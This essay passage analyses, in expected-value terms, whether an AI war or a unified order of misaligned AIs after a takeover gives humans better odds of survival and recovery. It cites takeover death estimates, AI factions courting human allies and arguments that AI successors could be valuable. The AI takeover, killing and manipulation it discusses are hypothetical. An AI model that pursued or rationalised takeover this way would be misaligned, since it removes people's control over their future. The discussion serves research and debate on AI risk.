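Attack time is how long the first system needs to prepare its attack, lag time is how far behind it the second system is, and defence time is how long the second system needs to prepare its defence. Each time is modelled as uncertain, with an average and a modest spread. If the averages are 6 days for attack, 60 for lag and 3 for defence, the first system is almost certain to win outright. If the average attack time is 30 days and the average lag is 15, its chance of winning outright falls to about 0.3%.

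Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a provisional case that attacks will be quick compared with both the time by which rivals trail the leader and the time needed to mount a defence. An attacker needs to find only one weakness in a computer system, while a defender has to find and fix nearly all of them. In the AI Futures Project scenario, the leading company's two rivals are a month behind. If an attack took a week to prepare, the leader's AI could disable the others before they could respond. Such a war would quickly lead to a unified order under a victor that had hardly been weakened.

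### How many people would die

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on AI takeover, guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction within 300 years and would kill about 50% of people in expectation. The estimates combine three causes of death.

| Cause | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion that makes the Earth uninhabitable | 15% |
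| AI systems that actively want to kill people, or do something equivalent | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% |

These add up to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die on average, which accounts for the rest of the 50%.

The figure for industrial expansion is fairly low because sparing humans would take so little time and so few resources. Greenblatt thinks it would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs will eventually have. A very slight concern for humans would therefore often be enough for the AIs to spare them. The notes give an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because they care a little or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would offer them something in return.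 They also give a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. Together, these figures imply about a 70% chance that such a motive protects humanity. Greenblatt then allows for AIs that care more than slightly or don't want to expand quickly.

The 85% estimate is easy to dispute. One commenter accepts the structure of the argument but puts the chance of any concern at all at no more than 10–15%. At that probability, industrial expansion would usually kill everyone.

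Greenblatt acknowledges that competition makes it much less reassuring that an AI could spare humans with little sacrifice. A single AI in control would lose almost nothing by delaying its expansion for a month. Suppose instead that two rival AI systems each double their industrial capacity every month. If one pauses for a month to protect the Earth's climate, it will have half its rival's capacity when it resumes, and it may lose the war. Both could prefer that humans survive and still destroy the conditions people need to live. Fighting also gives a system more reasons to kill people directly. Greenblatt notes that the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that one of them would benefit from something like a pandemic. However, an AI that needs human allies for a while has a reason to kill fewer people.

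The number of survivors matters for recovery, and an average death toll of 50% could be misleading. Hospitals, power grids and armies keep deaths down until they fail, after which deaths can rise very quickly. People who saw the oceans starting to boil would also fight back, which would give the machines a reason to kill them all. So a takeover might usually kill either very few people or everyone. Recovery after a war seems to depend on the outcomes in between, in which the fighting is destructive enough to break the machines' control but leaves enough people to rebuild.

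Greenblatt's figures don't separate AI conflict from a unified AI order, so they don't provide a value for Δe. If p is the share of takeovers that lead to conflict, the overall risk of extinction is

(1 − p) × the risk under a unified order + p × the risk under conflict.

Very different pairs of risks give the same total of 25%:

| Share of takeovers that lead to conflict | Extinction under a unified order | Extinction under conflict | Δe in percentage points |
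|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 5% | −25 |
| 20% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 20% | 15% | 65% | +50 |
| 50% | 10% | 40% | +30 |

The stalemate Wu describes would fit the first row, though Wu gives no probabilities. Greenblatt's remarks about competition suggest the last two rows and seem more relevant to an open war. A positive Δe is therefore the better guess, but the figure of 50 points is only an illustration.

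Astral Codex Ten reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave about a 5% chance to a future in which many misaligned AI systems find it useful to keep something like capitalism and democracy. Humans would live on under the same laws, poor and with little power. This estimate doesn't help much with Δr either, because the AI systems in that future compete peacefully and humans end up with something close to disempowered survival.

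### From survival to recovery

People who survived an AI war would still have to do several things to recover. The table below divides recovery into steps and gives an optimistic and a pessimistic probability for each, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded. The probabilities are illustrative.

| Step | Hopeful | Bleak |
|---|---|---|
| Some humans survive the war | 25% | 25% |
| No AI system can still control them | 10% | 0.1% |
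| They rebuild an advanced civilisation | 50% | 10% |
| They keep control of it | 50% | 10% |
| **Recovery** | **About 0.6%** | **2.5 in a million** |

If a unified order offered no chance of recovery and Δe were 50 points, recovery would have to be worth more than 81 times as much as disempowered survival to justify the war under the hopeful column's figures, and more than 200,001 times as much under the bleak column's. It would be hard to prove either set of figures unreasonable.

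The second step is probably the hardest, because whatever destroys the machines is likely to kill people too. Electronics can operate in climates that humans can't survive, and a single working data centre with some robots might be enough for an AI to start again. The last step is also harder than it looks, because the survivors' descendants would have the same reasons to build powerful AI as their ancestors did, and perhaps only a vague memory of what went wrong.

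Long chains of this kind can understate the probability of recovery, since each extra step lowers the total and people tend to overlook alternatives. For instance, an AI might free a surviving group as a reward for helping in the war, which would bypass the second step. The true probability could therefore be higher than the bleak figure, though it could also be lower than the hopeful one.

### Unknown odds and tiny odds

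Perhaps nobody can estimate such chances. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity, so insiders quote their "p(doom)", a best guess. Human recovery after AI had taken over and gone to war with itself is even further from anything people have observed.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that decision-makers have to use probabilities even when they are rough and contested. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials, and NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Someone choosing between AI conflict and a unified order would be in the same position, because doing nothing would also affect which one came about.

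Not knowing the chance of recovery doesn't show that it is tiny. Yudkowsky makes a related point in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009), that a very large payoff doesn't show that its probability is small. According to a comment headed *Pascal's Wager Is Defined by Low Probabilities Not by Large Payoffs*, a choice is Pascal's wager only if the whole route to humanity being all right has a tiny probability. Giving one more dollar to a large and promising project is therefore not Pascal's wager, even if that dollar has only a minute chance of making the difference. The stipulated war is Pascalian by this test, since the whole route to recovery has a chance of one in a million.

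Some small probabilities are well supported. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* notes that jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and that pilots sensibly train for failures most of them will never see. A commenter on the essay argues that even a one-in-a-trillion chance can be worth acting on if it comes from good models, such as those astronomers use to track asteroids. Pascalian probabilities, by contrast, are more or less made up and could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude. A one-in-a-million chance of recovery from an AI war is clearly a made-up estimate, though the true chance could be far higher as well as far lower.

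*Probing the Improbable* (2008) explains why very low estimates in particular deserve suspicion. A risk assessment gives the probability of an event only on the condition that its main argument is correct. Suppose a careful analysis finds that an AI war would give humans a one-in-a-billion chance of recovery, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, in which case the true figure is one in 1,000. The overall probability is then

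0.99 × 0.000000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001,

or about one in 100,000. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Even someone who was 90% sure that this correction was misguided, and gave it only a 10% weight, would end up with about one in a million, a thousand times the original estimate.

An argument with a few plausible steps isn't enough to justify confidence that human recovery is practically impossible, either after a war among AI systems or under a unified order. Raising the probability of recovery in both cases doesn't necessarily increase the difference between them.

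### Adjusting for unreliable estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks people should greatly reduce the expected value they assign to a gamble when their estimate is unreliable. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) starts by comparing a restaurant with 3 reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would rightly trust the second more. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate accounts for the number of reviews by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average, which was 3.66. The same rule would give the restaurants adjusted scores of about 3.97 and 4.70.

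Karnofsky applies the idea to estimates of how much good an action would do. Suppose that, before looking at the details, we expect a typical action to have a value of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. An analysis then estimates the action's value as X, with an error whose standard deviation is s. If both the prior expectation and the error follow a normal distribution, the best estimate after combining them is

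X / (1 + s²).

| Estimated value | Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | About 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | About 0.001 |

In the last two rows, the error is as large as the estimate, and the larger estimate has the lower adjusted value. Karnofsky uses this reasoning to answer Pascal's mugger, arguing that the mugger's promises should count for less as they become more extravagant.

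The adjustment could easily reverse the decision about AI conflict. Suppose the added extinction risk would reduce value by 0.5 units, and people know this figure fairly well. A rough estimate of the gain from the added chance of recovery is 10 units, with an error of 10. If we take that estimate literally, the war is better by 9.5 units. After the adjustment, the gain is about 0.1 units and the war is worse by 0.4. If someone then argued that recovery was a hundred times more valuable, and the error grew in proportion, the case for war would become weaker still.

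This is sensible advice for someone reading a speculative spreadsheet, but it depends mostly on the assumption that values follow a normal distribution. A value ten standard deviations above the average is then about 5 × 10^21 times less likely than an average one, so the model practically rules out enormous gains before anyone looks at the evidence.

A different starting point gives a milder result. Suppose people initially think there is a one in 10,000 chance that war would raise the probability of recovery by one in 1,000, and that otherwise it would add nothing. They then read an analysis that supports the one in 1,000 figure, and such an analysis is four times as likely to appear if that figure is right. The probability that it is right rises to about four in 10,000, which makes the average value of Δr four in 10 million. With Δe at 50 points, the break-even ratio rises from 501 to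 about 1.25 million. The adjustment is severe but fixed, so a more valuable recovery could still make up for it.

There is no obvious way to choose between these starting points. Karnofsky says it is hard to know what a charity's "average" comparison should be, and he has more confidence in the intuitions behind the method than in the formula. The problem is worse for AI wars, which have no track record. Also, someone who has already lowered their estimate of Δr because stories of human triumph sound too good to be true shouldn't lower it again for the same reason.

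### The leverage penalty

In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky discusses another reason to distrust claims of enormous influence, from the economist Robin Hanson. If X people exist, only a few of them can decide what happens to all the others. Before looking at any evidence, each person should therefore assume a chance of being one of those few that is roughly proportional to 1/X. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. A mugger who promises to save ten times as many people becomes about ten times less believable, so the expected value of the offer stays the same.

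The penalty would give humans a reason to ignore extravagant promises from an AI that wanted them to start a war, but much less reason to ignore the possibility of recovery itself. Yudkowsky supposes, very roughly, that the reachable universe could support 10^80 centuries of life, and that its fate depends on the 100 billion humans who have ever lived. The prior probability of being in such a special position is about 10^-68. Overcoming that prior takes only about 226 bits of evidence, and people get far more than that by seeing that they live on Earth at an early point in its history.

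Once people know that, the penalty for also being among those who influence an AI war is comparatively small. Even if only 10,000 of the 100 billion humans who have ever lived were in that position, the chance of being one of them would still be one in 10 million, and members of a council that controlled the decision would have plenty of evidence that they were on it. The penalty also concerns how many people depend on the decision, not whether survivors could defeat a damaged machine.

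Taken too far, the penalty stops people from learning from evidence. Yudkowsky's "muggle" refuses to believe a mugger who tears open the sky, because no evidence a human could see would overcome a prior of one in a googolplex. The muggle later rejects a colleague's excellent theory of dark energy because it implies that humanity's descendants could number a googolplex. Yudkowsky would instead treat strong evidence for something he had thought almost impossible as a sign that his original probability was wrong. If half the AI systems in the world suddenly fell silent, people who had put the chance of recovery at one in a trillion should ask why they had been so sure, not just multiply their estimate by some modest factor.

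### Recovery under a unified order

The example assumes that a unified order has zero probability of ending in human recovery, which may be its most doubtful assumption. A ruling AI could develop a fault after a thousand years, or a coalition could fall apart. Aliens who cared about humans might pay for their freedom as well as their survival. In each case, humans would be more likely to benefit if they hadn't already died in a war.

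Suppose that q is the chance that humans eventually recover, provided they don't go extinct first. With extinction risks of 25% and 75%, the added recovery chance is

Δr = 0.25 × q under conflict − 0.75 × q under a unified order.

So war raises the chance of recovery only if it makes survivors more than three times as likely to recover. In the stipulated example, q under conflict is four in a million. If q under a unified order were 1.33 in a million, Δr would be zero, and if it were two in a million, Δr would be negative. If Δr were negative, the war would be a mistake in expected value terms however valuable recovery was, and a more valuable recovery would make it a worse one.

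A long-lasting order needs only a tiny yearly chance of failure to reach these figures. If it had a one-in-a-billion chance each year of collapsing and leaving humans free, the cumulative chance of recovery would match the war's after about 1,333 years and be about 750 times as high after a million years. A defender of the war could answer that AI systems don't age and can copy their goals exactly, so the yearly chance of collapse might soon fall to almost zero. That is possible, but believing it requires great confidence in the stability of a kind of government that has never existed. Recovery after a million years might also be worth less than recovery now, though this affects V more than Δr.

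Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, use a similar thought to defend refusing the mugger. People notice a tiny chance of a great reward when someone offers it, but refusing may also leave them many chances of similar rewards that nobody points out. Their Pascal first tries a simpler defence, that the mugger is less likely to keep a larger promise. The mugger answers by introducing a boss with exponentially many helpers, each silently making the same promise. A stranger then asks how Pascal knows that these people are working with the mugger and not against him.

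Humans who received an offer from an AI faction should ask the same question. The faction would describe in detail how its victory would set them free. But its rivals, or a later dissenter within a unified order, might also free people who stayed out of the war, even without having promised to. Humans therefore have good reason not to treat the faction's offer as their only route to recovery. The two routes are not necessarily equally likely to succeed, because the reasons for expecting recovery after a war are quite different from those for expecting it under a stable order. Yudkowsky also argues in *Pascal's Muggle* that opposite possibilities would almost never cancel exactly, and that even a minute imbalance matters when the stakes are large enough.

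What counts for an expected value maximiser is the average of Δr over everything it might be. Here are some examples, again with Δe at 50 points:

| Beliefs about the effect of war on recovery | Average Δr | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Certain that it adds one in a million | One in a million | 500,001 |
| 60% that it adds two in a million, 40% that it subtracts three in a million | 0 | None |
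| 50.1% that it adds one in a million, 49.9% that it subtracts one in a million | Two in a billion | About 250 million |

People with the beliefs in the second row think war would probably help, but they still have no reason to start it. In the third row, the case for war rests on a difference of 0.2 percentage points between two guesses. Nobody could defend a difference that small, so a person with beliefs like these should probably admit they don't know whether Δr is positive.

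The case for a positive Δr is strongest if the war comes early, while AI systems still need people and could still destroy each other. Astral Codex Ten predicts that within a few years AI systems will be too far ahead for humans to do them serious damage. After that, a war would be increasingly likely to kill everyone or leave one system in complete control, and waiting under a unified order could easily offer a better chance of recovery.

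### Evidence that would narrow the range

Forecasters could start by giving four probabilities instead of one: the chances of extinction and of recovery, each under conflict and under a unified order. This would show whether those who consider extinction likely after a takeover are mostly thinking of war, and whether they have any view about recovery, though it wouldn't make their guesses more scientific.

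Experiments could help show whether AI systems would ally with humans. Researchers could train AI systems separately, give them conflicting goals, and put them in simulated negotiations with a weaker human party. They could vary how freely the systems can talk to each other and whether they can inspect each other's code. If the systems nearly always combined against the human, even when it offered them a better deal, that would be strong evidence against humans finding allies among them. If they often broke their agreements with each other, war would look more likely, and an alliance with humans might too. Results from today's systems might not carry over to far more capable ones, so large effects across several generations of models would be more persuasive than any single result.

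The physical questions are easier to study. Engineers can estimate how long data centres, power stations and chip factories would run without human workers, and how much damage would stop robots from repairing them. Comparing these estimates with what small groups of people need to survive would show whether any realistic level of destruction would disable the machines and spare the humans. If not, the main route to recovery disappears, and Δr probably falls by several orders of magnitude. Research on computer security could show whether attackers are likely to win before their rivals can respond.

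Evidence about unified orders matters just as much. Researchers could test whether AI systems keep the same goals over long periods, through many rounds of copying and self-modification, and whether agreements between them last. Frequent drift would suggest that a unified order might eventually lose control, which would raise the chance of human recovery without a war. But the order might also stop sparing humans, so the same finding would raise the risk of human extinction under it.

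## How much better is recovery than survival under AI rule?

The break-even inequality depends on V/d, the ratio of the value of recovery to the value of disempowered survival, as well as on Δr, so even a good estimate of Δr wouldn't settle the choice. Plausible values of V/d range from about 1 to 10^36. Better forecasts alone wouldn't remove this disagreement, because much of it is about ethics.

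### Bostrom's population estimates

The best-known large figures come from Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Bostrom supposes the Earth stays habitable for at least another billion years and can sustain at least a billion people at a time. That allows 10^18 years of human life, or about 10^16 lives of normal length. If humans also settle the part of the universe they can reach, Bostrom's lower bound is 10^34 years of biological human life, or 10^54 years of life if most future people are minds running on computers.

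Suppose that disempowered humans keep the Earth for the full billion years, that a recovered civilisation settles space, and that every year of life is equally good. V/d is then 10^34 / 10^18 = 10^16, or 10^36 if minds can run on computers.

Rearranging the break-even inequality shows that Δr/Δe must exceed 1/(V/d − 1).

| V/d | Δr/Δe must exceed | Added recovery chance needed if Δe is 50 points |
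|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/9 | 5.6% |
| 1,000,000 | About one in a million | About one in 2 million |
| 10^16 | About one in 10^16 | About one in 20 quadrillion |

Only the last two rows raise a worry about fanaticism. Someone who needs a 5.6% chance of recovery before accepting the war is making a risky bet, but isn't relying on a tiny probability. In the last row, 50 percentage points of extra extinction risk would be justified by a chance of recovery half as large as the chance Pascal gives the mugger of keeping his promise in Bostrom's story. A large ratio doesn't make every supporter of war a fanatic, though. If the war added 0.6 percentage points to the chance of recovery, as in the hopeful estimate, any ratio above 81 would justify it, and the argument wouldn't depend on the value of settling other galaxies.

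Bostrom's figures describe what is possible, not what recovered humans would probably achieve. They might never leave the Earth, or might find that AI probes had already reached the nearest stars. Suppose they had a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the reachable universe and otherwise stayed on Earth. V would still average about 10 million times d, so expected value theory would favour a war with a one-in-a-million chance of recovery. But the chance that the war led to a settled universe would be one in 10^15. Anyone who ignores very small probabilities should therefore check whether an average value for V already includes one.

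If recovery meant only a free civilisation on Earth, V/d would depend on how much better free lives are and how many more people could live them. With the same number of people and lives twice as good, the ratio would be 2, and Δr would have to exceed Δe.

### If only people alive now count

The large ratios assume the total view, on which an outcome's value is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives. On a person-affecting view, one outcome can't be better than another unless it is better for someone. Gustafsson and Kosonen explain in *Prudential Longtermism* why this seems to exclude the far future. Almost anything people do now changes who will be born later. If existing is neither better nor worse for a person than never existing, people now can benefit only those already alive, and perhaps some who will exist very soon. The trillions who might live in a recovered civilisation then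 add nothing to V.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, estimates that people alive now have an average remaining life expectancy of about 40 years. If a successful superintelligence developed medicine that kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, their life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence would therefore increase life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below about 97%. Bostrom compares this to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

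That paper is about whether to build superintelligence, not whether to fight a war after humans have lost control, but its figures give a rough limit on how much people already alive could gain from recovery. If recovery brings 1,400 years of life and AI rule brings 40, V/d is 35. With Δe at 50 points, the war would have to add about 1.5% to the chance of recovery, which is more than even the hopeful estimate of 0.6%.

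A ratio of 35 also favours the case for war, because survivors would have to rebuild an advanced civilisation and develop the new medicine before they died of old age. If rebuilding took 200 years, nobody alive at the time of the war would get the extra centuries. A unified AI order would already have the technology, and if it gave people the same medicine, V/d would be close to 1.

Impatience lowers the ratio too. One of Bostrom's models applies a 3% annual discount to future years of life. If the yearly death rate is constant, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The ratio falls from 35 to 1.8, so the added recovery chance would have to exceed the added extinction risk.

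But person-affecting views don't always keep V small. Carl Shulman points out in *Person-affecting views may be dominated* (2019) that advanced technology could give existing people extremely long lives, or let them think so fast that they experience many years in one. Gustafsson and Kosonen examine several ways this might happen. Stopping ageing alone wouldn't be enough, because accidents and illness would still kill people. At the death rate of Americans aged 30, life expectancy would be about 770 years, and only 27% of people would reach 1,000.

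Uploading, which means scanning a brain and running a simulation of it, could offer far more. One difficulty is that a very old simulation might remember almost nothing of the original person. Suppose the simulation keeps a fraction w of its psychology each year, and that a future year matters to the person only in proportion to what remains of them. An endless simulated life is then worth

w + w² + w³ + … = w/(1 − w)

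years. If w is 99%, that comes to 99 years. So a person who changes at that rate gains less from living forever as a simulation than from a few centuries without forgetting.

Copying might get around this limit. Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that two simulations that live for three years each are better for the original person than one that lives for four. Adding a one-year simulation to the four-year one doesn't seem to make things worse for the person, who still has everything they had before. Taking one year from the first simulation and giving two to the second then looks like an improvement, and it leaves two simulations with three years each. If this is right, each copy also has a reason to want more copies, and the value of the future for a single living person could grow enormously.

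The argument depends on a person caring about two copies as they would about their own survival. Many people wouldn't, and someone who thinks of a copy as another person could deny that the second simulation is worth anything to them. The same technology could raise d. Greenblatt suggests in notes for Redwood Research that keeping humans alive as uploads might take only about a trillionth of an AI's resources, so an AI order could run human minds for a very long time too.

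Choosing a person-affecting view to keep V small has drawbacks. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson argues that robustly rejecting the importance of the far future has severe theoretical drawbacks, which are probably worse than those of accepting it. Anyone who holds such a view for other reasons can still use it here, but needs to say what they think about copies.

### The value of a civilisation run by AI

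The calculations so far include only what happens to humans. A unified AI order might also build a civilisation of its own, with trillions of minds. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) describes a prevailing approach to improving the future that treats misaligned AI takeover, like human extinction, as having roughly zero value. If the AI civilisation would in fact be valuable, a war that frees humans by destroying the machines could do more harm than good.

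Let A be the value of an AI-run civilisation, not counting any humans in it, and let Δa be the amount by which war lowers the probability that such a civilisation exists. If the values add up, conflict has the higher expected value when

**Δr(V − d) > Δe·d + Δa·A.**

Suppose that humans recover only if no AI can still control them, and that a unified order would never fall. Every recovery then comes with the loss of the AI civilisation, so Δa is at least as large as Δr. If A is as large as V, the war can't be worthwhile, whatever the odds.

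Δa would probably be much larger than Δr, because machines can destroy each other without humans recovering. On the earlier estimates of each step towards recovery, the war has a 10% chance of leaving no AI able to control people in the hopeful case, but only a 0.6% chance of recovery. In the bleak case, the figures are 0.1% and 2.5 in a million. If we treat the loss of control as the end of the AI civilisation and ignore d, the war is worthwhile only if A is below about 6% of V in the hopeful case and 0.25% in the bleak one. A more valuable human future doesn't strengthen the case for war if A rises with it, as it would if both civilisations could use the same galaxies.

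Matthew Barnett argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that A could be about as large as V on a total utilitarian view. First, he thinks misaligned AIs may well be conscious. Octopuses and humans seem to have developed consciousness separately, since their last common ancestor was a simple flatworm, and most theories explain consciousness by how a system processes information, not by its biology. An AI with a strange goal could still enjoy achieving it, just as people enjoy owning luxury watches. Second, humans aren't especially devoted to filling the universe with happiness. Most would spend their wealth on themselves and their families, and many would leave nature alone even where using it could support many more happy minds. AIs that learned from human writing would probably share some human ideas about what is valuable.

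The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom Barnett quotes, thinks this kind of sympathy comes from comparing AIs to children. He finds it just as realistic to compare them to companies, and to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of profit.

Greenblatt raised a different objection in the comments on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. He expects nearly all the value in the future to come from people or AIs who deliberately try to create it, rather than from minds that happen to enjoy their work. He also expects thoughtful humans to converge on values like his own more than AIs would. He thinks even an AI trying to create good experiences could easily produce 100 times less value with the same computing power. Barnett replied that happiness counts just as much when someone pursues it selfishly. Greenblatt answered that selfish beings have little reason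 to create more beings, so they would use a universe very inefficiently.

Another commenter, Rohin Shah, proposed a toy model with a million possible sets of values, one of which is Shah's own. Humans hold some of these, including Shah's, while the AIs hold a random selection. If humans hold a thousand and everyone gets an equal share of the future, Shah's values get a thousandth of a human future. They get a millionth of an AI future on average, because the AIs probably don't hold them. So by Shah's standards, A would be about 0.1% of V.

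Greenblatt and Shah have the better argument against treating the two civilisations as equal, because some humans are known to care about what a total utilitarian cares about, while nobody knows what a misaligned AI would care about. But to justify the war, A must also be a small enough fraction of V. If A were 1% of V, as Greenblatt's factor of 100 would suggest for AIs that want to create good experiences, the war would pass the test in the hopeful case and fail it in the bleak one. With Shah's 0.1%, it would pass in both. Uncertainty about A makes the tests harder to pass. Someone who gives Barnett a 10% chance of being right should use an average A of at least 10% of V, which is too high in either case.

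If a single AI won the war quickly and then built the same civilisation, A would matter much less. Δa would be tiny, but so would the chance of human recovery.

Tom Davidson makes a related case in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness, whereas developers try to reward AIs for being kind and honest. If an AI took over, training would have failed to make it accept human control but might still have given it many good values. Davidson worries that future systems will spend most of their training on automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness, so they might waste much of the future. He still expects them to create a lot of value by human standards.

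Davidson compares AI rule with rule by one person or a small group, not with a free human civilisation. This matters because the survivors of an AI war might end up under a warlord. If recovery requires humans to go on to build something very valuable, a brutal dictatorship wouldn't count as recovery and Δr should be lower, but if it does count, V should be lower.

Some people would leave A out entirely because they care about humans in particular. Nina Panickssery, in *Why I Am Not a Successionist*, prefers a future in which our descendants spread through space to one in which AIs create more total value. But she would still accept building a worthy AI successor if human extinction were nearly inevitable. Barnett describes, and rejects, another position, that the survival of the human species matters most. This position gives little support for the war, because if survival is most of what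 matters, d is close to V and freedom isn't nearly worth tripling the risk of extinction.

The idea that AIs could be worthy successors to humans has become more popular, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports that Google co-founder Larry Page called digital life the natural next step in cosmic evolution. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that such ideas spread because the dangers of AI are painful to think about, and seeing human replacement as desirable or heroic is comforting. This explanation is a reason to check the arguments carefully, but it doesn't show that an AI civilisation would be worthless.

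The form of the AI order might also matter. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Should The Future Be Human?* lists features that would make AIs more acceptable successors, including consciousness, clearly distinct individuals, and an interest in art and philosophy. A lasting coalition could contain many individuals, while a single system running the whole world might be more like one mind. Someone who thinks value depends on having many different lives could give the single system a much lower A.

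### How good could disempowered survival be?

The ratio of 10^16 holds only if humans under AI rule get the Earth and nothing else. AIs that cared about people might give them much more. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the AIs let humans use a thousandth of the reachable universe, though humans still have no say over whether they keep it. If value rises in proportion to resources, d averages at least a hundred-thousandth of V, and the ratio is at most 100,000. A war with a one-in-a-million chance of recovery then fails the expected value test by a wide margin. Anyone who uses the Bostrom ratio has to be almost certain that the AIs wouldn't be this generous.

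Such generosity is far from guaranteed. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes thinks that even an AI that dislikes killing people would give them only what they need to stay alive and perhaps happy. Greenblatt points out that an AI with very little concern for humans might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter.

For people alive now, how much better recovery is than survival depends heavily on the quality of life under AI rule. The table below assumes that a good year of life has a value of 1, that recovery brings 1,400 good years, and that Δe is 50 points. The quality figures are illustrative.

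| Life under AI rule | Years | Value of each year | V/d | Added recovery chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable, with rejuvenation | 1,400 | 0.9 | 1.1 | Impossible |
| Comfortable, with an ordinary lifespan | 40 | 0.9 | 39 | 1.3% |
| Barely tolerable confinement | 40 | 0.05 | 700 | 0.07% |
| No better than extinction | 40 | 0 | No finite ratio | Any increase |

In the first row, Δr would have to be nine times Δe, which would put Δr above 100%. In the third row, a recovery of ordinary human proportions is 700 times as good as staying alive under AI rule. The ratio is high because confinement is so bad, not because the payoff is astronomically large.

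People would find it hard to tell which row they were in. Greenblatt's definition of death includes changes that AIs might make to people without their informed consent, such as rewiring everyone's brain to approve strongly of the AI. So a population that sincerely praised its rulers might contain no survivors by this definition. Comfort under AI rule might also not last. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* describes a scenario in which two AI systems rule jointly and the remaining humans don't notice the change that leads to their extermination, because they no longer have the power to investigate threats to their security.

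Forecasters should not count the danger of later extermination twice. If they include it in the probability of extinction, d should be the value of survival that lasts. They could instead count a short period of comfortable life as survival and give it a low d. Lowering d and also raising the unified order's extinction risk for the same reason would make the war look better than it is.

If d equals the value of extinction, the extra extinction risk destroys nothing of value. Leaving aside any AI civilisation, the inequality becomes Δr·V > 0, so the war is better whenever it adds any chance of a recovery worth having. Even a single village whose people live moderately good lives would be enough. Choosing the war then doesn't depend on an enormous payoff, so the charge of fanaticism no longer applies. If AI rule were worse than extinction for the people living under it, d would be negative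 and the case for war would be stronger.

People who describe AI takeover as a future of roughly zero value may mean only that it is worth very little compared with the future humans could have if they recovered control. A billion people living good lives for a billion years would have 10^18 years of life, which is tiny compared with 10^34 but still much better than extinction. Someone who gives up those lives for a slim chance of a future 10^16 times larger is still taking the gamble that critics call fanatical. To escape the charge, they would have to believe that those lives were hardly worth living. Most people serving life sentences would rather live than die, so loss of freedom alone probably doesn't make a life that bad.
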